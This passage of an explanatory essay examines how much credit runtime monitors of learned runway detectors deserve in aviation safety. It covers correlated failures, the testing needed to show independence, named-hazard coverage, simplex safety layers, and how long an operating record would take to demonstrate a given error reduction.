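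Language-model agents show the same pattern. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents that shared a model failed together on 36.3 per cent of missions, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Using models from different vendors reduced the dependence but did not remove it.

Engineers cannot easily verify independence at these rates. Testing the networks separately to show that each errs at most once in 1,000 approaches takes about 7,400 approaches in total, if both results must hold together with 95 per cent confidence. Showing directly that both are wrong on the same approach less than once in a million takes three million. Assuming independence avoids almost all of that testing, so the design needs to support the assumption. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests giving the monitor a different type of input data and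 a separate computer, and warns about shared systems such as GPS.

### Covering named hazards and bounding the rest

Defenders of monitoring can accept these limits and argue that no aircraft component has to catch every failure. Engineers can list specific hazards, such as a blurred lens, glare or a misaligned camera, and design a test for each one. The impossibility results don't rule this out, because they concern unspecified shifts. For failures outside the list, the design has to limit the harm, for example through run-time assurance.

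*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends linking each monitor to a stated assumption, a signal, a threshold and a response with a deadline, and says that local protection must remain available when central monitoring fails. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) shows that, with such a design, a fault in the learned part can cause harm only if the verified safety layer also fails. This guarantee excludes systems that the safety layer does not monitor, such as the brakes it needs for an emergency stop.

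This reply is good when a trusted sensor can detect the danger, as satellite navigation can on a taxiway, but it is much weaker for a landing pad where only the learned detector can find people.

The list also limits how much credit the statistical monitor deserves. If the named hazards cause 90 per cent of the model's dangerous errors and the monitor catches 99 per cent of those, it reduces undetected errors by a factor of about nine. Catching all of them would raise the factor only to ten, because the remaining tenth of the errors are outside the monitor's scope.

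### An operating record that would settle the credit

An airline could measure the monitor's benefit by running the runway detector and its monitor on ordinary flights without letting either influence the aircraft. After each landing, analysts would use the flight recordings to identify the detector's dangerous errors, then check whether the monitor had raised an alarm in time. The engineers should set the list of hazards and the thresholds before the flights, since it is easy to name a hazard after seeing the error it caused.

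Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000, and 100 aircraft each make 1,500 approaches a year. If the monitor catches every error, the record would support these claims at 95 per cent confidence:

| Reduction in undetected errors | Independent errors, none missed | Approaches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 30 | 30,000 | 10 weeks |
| 100 times | 300 | 300,000 | 2 years |
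| 1,000 times | 3,000 | 3 million | 20 years |

Several errors at one airport in the same weather should count as one event, so the real times would be longer. The airline should also report false alarms. For comparison, the three monitors in the runway experiment together achieved a reduction of only about two.

The same record would show how complete the list of hazards is. If 300 independent errors all had causes on the list, unlisted causes would account for at most about 1 per cent of errors, at 95 per cent confidence. Staged tests could add evidence on rare hazards such as a cracked lens, but they could not show how often unlisted hazards occur.

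A new version of the detector would need a new record. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that the particular pairing of model and detection method accounted for over 20 per cent of the variation in detection performance. An airline that retrained its detector every year could therefore never complete the two-year record needed to show a hundredfold reduction.
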